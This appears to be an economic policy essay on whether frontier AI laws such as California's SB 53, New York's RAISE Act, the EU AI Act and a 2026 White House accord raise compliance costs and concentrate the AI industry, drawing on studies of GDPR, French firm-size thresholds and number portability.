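Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained the most market share. Websites can get into trouble for what their suppliers do with visitors' data, so they probably felt safer with a familiar name. A bank that had to answer for its AI model might also choose a familiar supplier, even if the law exempted small AI developers from paperwork.

The overall effect on concentration was gone by the end of 2018. Websites may have panicked at first, or they may have relaxed when regulators issued few fines. But the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, so strict enforcement may well make this kind of concentration permanent.

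The same law had a larger effect on phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. These losses can matter even though many apps have hardly any users, because developers rarely know in advance which app will succeed, and fewer attempts mean fewer hits. Using a model of the market, the study estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

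That estimate leaves out whatever people gained in privacy. Because the law affected most apps at once, the estimate mainly compares the store before and after the law, so other changes in the store could explain part of the fall. Even if the true effect was half as large, it would be a serious warning against imposing paperwork on thousands of small AI developers. The estimate is less relevant to frontier AI, where only about a dozen companies compete and very few try to join them.

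### What a threshold does to the numbers

A rule that cost every AI company $5 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one that takes in $50 billion. If both had profit margins of 15% before the rule, it would take two-thirds of the small company's profit and less than a thousandth of the large one's.

Now suppose the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The small company pays nothing and the large one still pays 0.01% of its revenue, so the rule now slightly favours the small company. A company with revenue just above $500 million pays the largest share, but that is still only 1%.

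A threshold can also discourage firms from growing, and the best evidence comes from France. French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including a works council and more elaborate procedures for redundancies. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the proportion of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control, firms just below the line increased their innovation much less than other firms did. By the study's estimate, the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. The loss is almost entirely in small improvements, perhaps because a firm with a big idea expects to grow far past 50 employees anyway.

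An AI company near a $500 million sales threshold is in a similar position. If it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $25 million in sales to pay for $5 million of compliance. A company that expects its sales to level off at $510 million would make more profit by staying at $499 million. But leading AI companies have grown much faster than typical French manufacturers. One that doubles its sales every year gets from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month, so it has little reason to hold back.

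### A rule that opened a market

Regulation can also make a market more competitive. Since November 2003, American mobile phone companies have had to let customers keep their numbers when they switch to a rival. Minjung Park (2011), in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, found that prices then fell by about 1% for the plans with the fewest minutes, 4.8% for medium plans and 6.8% for the largest. The heaviest users probably had the most to lose from changing numbers, and companies could no longer charge them more because of it.

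Its AI equivalent would let customers move their stored data, instructions and adapted models from one provider to another. The main frontier AI laws don't require this because they were written to deal with catastrophes. The EU's Data Act, which makes it easier to switch cloud providers and bans switching charges from January 2027, may do more for competition in AI than anything in the EU's AI Act.

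California has taken a small step in this direction. SB 53, the transparency law that Anthropic supported, includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. But that part takes effect only if the legislature funds it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

### The state laws

AI now has several sets of rules, and they differ a lot in how much force they have:

| | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Open-weight models |
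|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No exemption, but developers may release them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026, due to take effect in January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Basic duties from about 10²³ operations, full duties from 10²⁵ | Lighter duties below 10²⁵ |
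| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Six companies | No separate provision |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed on 30 November 2026 | Frontier developers | Government could block a release |

Every developer above California's compute threshold must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those also above the revenue threshold must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a large company can't avoid these additional requirements by splitting itself up.

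Brookings reported that some critics fear such thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", with companies staying just below them. The revenue threshold seems unlikely to have that effect. Even if compliance cost $25 million, Scott Alexander's allowance for a large company's safety tests, a company that doubled its sales every year would outgrow that cost in about four months. The compute threshold is easier to stay below, because developers can often get the same ability from less training.

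According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Epoch AI listed only three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By Epoch's admittedly speculative estimate, GPT-5 took about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations and would fall below the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking would also fall below it, having used a twenty-fourth of the threshold amount, yet it scored close to GPT-5. These are outsiders' estimates, and companies may have trained more models above the threshold than Epoch knows about. Still, the law could miss some models as capable as those it covers.

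In time the line may catch too many models instead. Epoch projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She worries that rules meant for a few dangerous systems will burden ordinary ones. California's revenue threshold protects small companies from much of this burden, because a small developer with a large model only has to publish basic facts, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk. State officials must also recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions.

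Because of California's revenue threshold, a company with little revenue could also build a very powerful model and avoid most of the state's duties. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close the gap without affecting small start-ups.

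The law probably costs the leading companies very little. The legislature noted that the major developers had already been publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law mostly obliges them to continue. A newcomer that crosses both thresholds has to set up the whole system from scratch. This gives the incumbents an advantage, but a small one compared with the cost of reaching those thresholds. The penalties are also light, at up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company with the full duties.

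SB 53 also leaves room for open-weight models. A developer can publish a model's weights as long as it publishes the required information, and the duty to describe security measures applies only to "unreleased" weights. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called that a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 does not include the shutdown requirement. A start-up that adapts someone else's open model probably falls outside SB 53, because coverage depends on how much computation the developer itself has used.

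New York's law went through a similar change. The first version covered models that cost at least $100 million in compute, as well as some smaller models distilled from them. IBM and Meta complained that it would burden small developers, PYMNTS reported. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it applied only to the very largest companies. The final version uses California's definitions.

Illinois has also adopted them, but it requires outside audits, which California and New York dropped. New York's audit requirement met fierce opposition, according to CSIS. California's legislators added one in July 2025 but later removed it. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

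This history only partly fits Stigler's theory. Companies did influence the rules, but mostly to weaken them, and weak rules are cheap for newcomers to follow too. In 2023, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, which would have fit the theory much better, but none of these states adopted them.

The companies still have a lot of influence. CSIS observes that largely the same few firms, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, advised legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. Some people who study the rules have also gone to work for these firms. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report about how to implement SB 53, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI. That doesn't make their advice wrong, but California will have trouble finding experts with no connection to the industry.

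The report describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and officials check the disclosures. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Such rules could hardly create the powerful licensing board Jeremy Howard fears, because no official decides who may build a model.

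The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them with a light national law. A bipartisan House draft uses California's thresholds, so even if Congress replaced the state laws, the new law might cover much the same companies.

### Europe's lower line

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. CSIS counted about 18 models above the EU's threshold in May 2026, six times as many as above California's.

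The EU's definition has no revenue test, so it could put a small company under the same duties as Google. Epoch AI estimates that France's Mistral used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for a model it released in 2024, when the company was much smaller than its American rivals. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance. That is enough to hurt the company, and GDPR shows that small European firms can suffer when they have the same duties as giants.

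But the EU is more flexible than California in some ways. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the best ones and so doesn't belong in the top group, according to Maldonado. The EU can also add a dangerous model that falls below the line, without waiting for a new law. This makes the rules harder to evade but gives officials more discretion. Large companies can afford lawyers to argue over how their models are classified, whereas a start-up may just build a smaller model.

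Europe excuses open-weight developers from some of the documentation if their licence lets people use and change the model freely. The exemption doesn't cover models above the systemic-risk line, though developers can still publish the weights of those models if they manage the risks. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took less than half of 10²⁵ operations, so a European start-up could build on one of the best open models of 2025 without the start-up or Kimi's developer crossing the line. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a company that modifies someone else's model as its developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

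Penalties can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, 3% is more than $10 billion, so this penalty, unlike California's, could deter even the leading companies. But a company with €50 million in revenue could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its revenue. A regulator would presumably ask for far less, but the maximum may still worry a small company's investors.

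### The White House accord

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI, on 29 September. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it recommends:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
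2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees all of them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation. David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

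A voluntary promise by six very large companies doesn't raise costs for anyone else. But it could affect competition later, because the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord says some of its measures might become law. If Congress copied those standards, the largest companies would have written the rules for their future competitors, much as Stigler would have predicted. A start-up with 40 employees is unlikely to have an internal audit team or a board committee to supervise one.

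Congress could avoid this by exempting small companies and inviting others to help write the standards. No start-ups or universities signed the accord. Nvidia did, but it makes most of its money selling chips to the other signatories, so it has an interest in rules that let them keep buying.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals from November would go much further than any of these rules. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants Congress to require:

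- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers that they license, examine every frontier model, and the government can block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit, such as a waiting period, prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
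- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block models would cover training and internal use as well as release. This fixes a weakness in Amodei's earlier plan, which might have let a company keep using a model that was too dangerous to sell. But if the government can forbid a company to train a model, it has much of the power of a licensing board, even if nobody has to apply for a licence. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. How well this process would protect newcomers depends on details he has not settled, such as how long a decision may take and whether a company can appeal to a court.

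The fifth principle could help newcomers or shut them out. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some test of ability and a start-up scores 80. If the law sets a ceiling that rises by ten points a year, the start-up can improve as fast as it likes until it reaches the ceiling, and the industry becomes more equal. If the law instead limits every company to a gain of ten points a year, the start-up stays 20 points behind for as long as the law lasts. So a legislator who wanted to protect competition should limit the frontier, not the companies behind it. The waiting period works the same way if it applies only to models more capable than any before them.

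Open-weight models seem harder to fit in. Officials will probably be stricter about a release that can never be reversed than about a service they can suspend. Amodei also wants strong security for model weights, partly to keep them from China. If Congress made that a legal duty for every frontier model, no company could publish one. Start-ups would then have to rent the best models from a few companies, including Anthropic, though many people would consider the restriction reasonable for the sake of safety.

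No one has published an estimate of what all five principles would cost together. Testing and evaluators might cost the leading AI companies tens of millions of dollars a year, if Alexander's figures are a guide. The speed limits would cost them far more by delaying their products, but because they burden whichever companies are ahead, they work against concentration.

Congress is unlikely to pass all of this soon. Democrats will take control of both houses in January and say AI is a top priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

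### How concentrated AI is without these rules

The leading AI companies grew large while America had no binding rules for frontier models. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated how much businesses spent on language models from each supplier:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
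| Everyone else | 31% | 12% |

The squares of the three named shares add up to about 2,690 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025, and the other suppliers would add a little to both. American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so this one was well above the threshold in both years, before SB 53 took effect. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and its figures are estimates, so the exact shares may be off. OpenAI also has a much larger share of consumer spending on AI. But OpenAI's fall from half the market to about a quarter shows that even a highly concentrated market can be very competitive.

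The cost of training is a much bigger obstacle than any rule now in force. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would exceed $1 billion by 2027. Alexander's estimate for GPT-6 was far higher, at $25 billion to $75 billion, probably in part because Cottier and colleagues count only the share of the chips' value that a run uses up, and not the price of building the data centre.

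The lower figure makes safety rules look more expensive. Spending $25 million on tests would add 2.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, compared with at most 0.1% by Alexander's estimate. Even so, a start-up that could raise $1 billion could almost certainly raise another $25 million. A start-up with $50 million in revenue couldn't afford the training run even without the tests, so exempting it from the rules would not enable it to train a frontier model.

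The gap in spending keeps growing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to an October article in Fortune. At $740 billion a year, the four companies together would spend $500 million, California's revenue threshold, about every six hours. Some of this spending is for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

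Newcomers can still reach the frontier if investors will fund them. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and by September 2026 its draft prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Basu reported. OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Few other start-ups can hope to raise that much, and even these two depend on larger companies for much of their compute.

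Compute has also moved away from the public sector. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing systems and finds that companies' share of their total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Governments and universities held most of the rest. The data cover only a small part of the world's AI compute, but few people in the field would dispute the trend. As a result, fewer scientists outside the companies can study the best models independently, which was one of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's main worries.

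Governments can also restrict access to AI without a frontier AI law. According to CSIS, the US government used its export control powers on 12 June 2026 to block people who weren't US citizens from using two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. This may not have affected competition between American companies much. But it was politically more drastic than anything in SB 53, because officials used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes to decide who in the world could use a technology.

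### What nobody can measure yet

It is too early to measure what SB 53 has done to competition. The law has been in force for less than a year, and the first reports it requires from state agencies aren't due until January. Those will cover incidents, whistleblowers and the law's definitions, but not how much companies spent on compliance.

Even with several years of data, researchers would struggle to isolate the law's effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg could follow thousands of websites, and Aghion and colleagues could compare French firms on either side of a regulatory threshold. But only a handful of AI companies are near the American thresholds, and most of them sell their products in California, so there is no good comparison group of unaffected companies. If nobody founds a new frontier laboratory in 2027, regulation could be the reason, but the price of chips is a more likely one.

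Better records would help. Companies could tell regulators what they spend on compliance and how much computation each model took, and officials could publish the totals without naming companies. Researchers could also check whether an unusual number of models are trained with just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, much as French firms cluster at 49 employees. Such a cluster would be good evidence that the thresholds affect what companies build.

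Political concentration is even harder to measure. Economists can add up market shares, but no similar index measures how easily an AI company's chief executive could defy a court, or how many officials would have to agree before a president could use a powerful model illegally. SB 53 isn't designed to prevent that kind of abuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and most of its duties concern accidents, weapons and crime.
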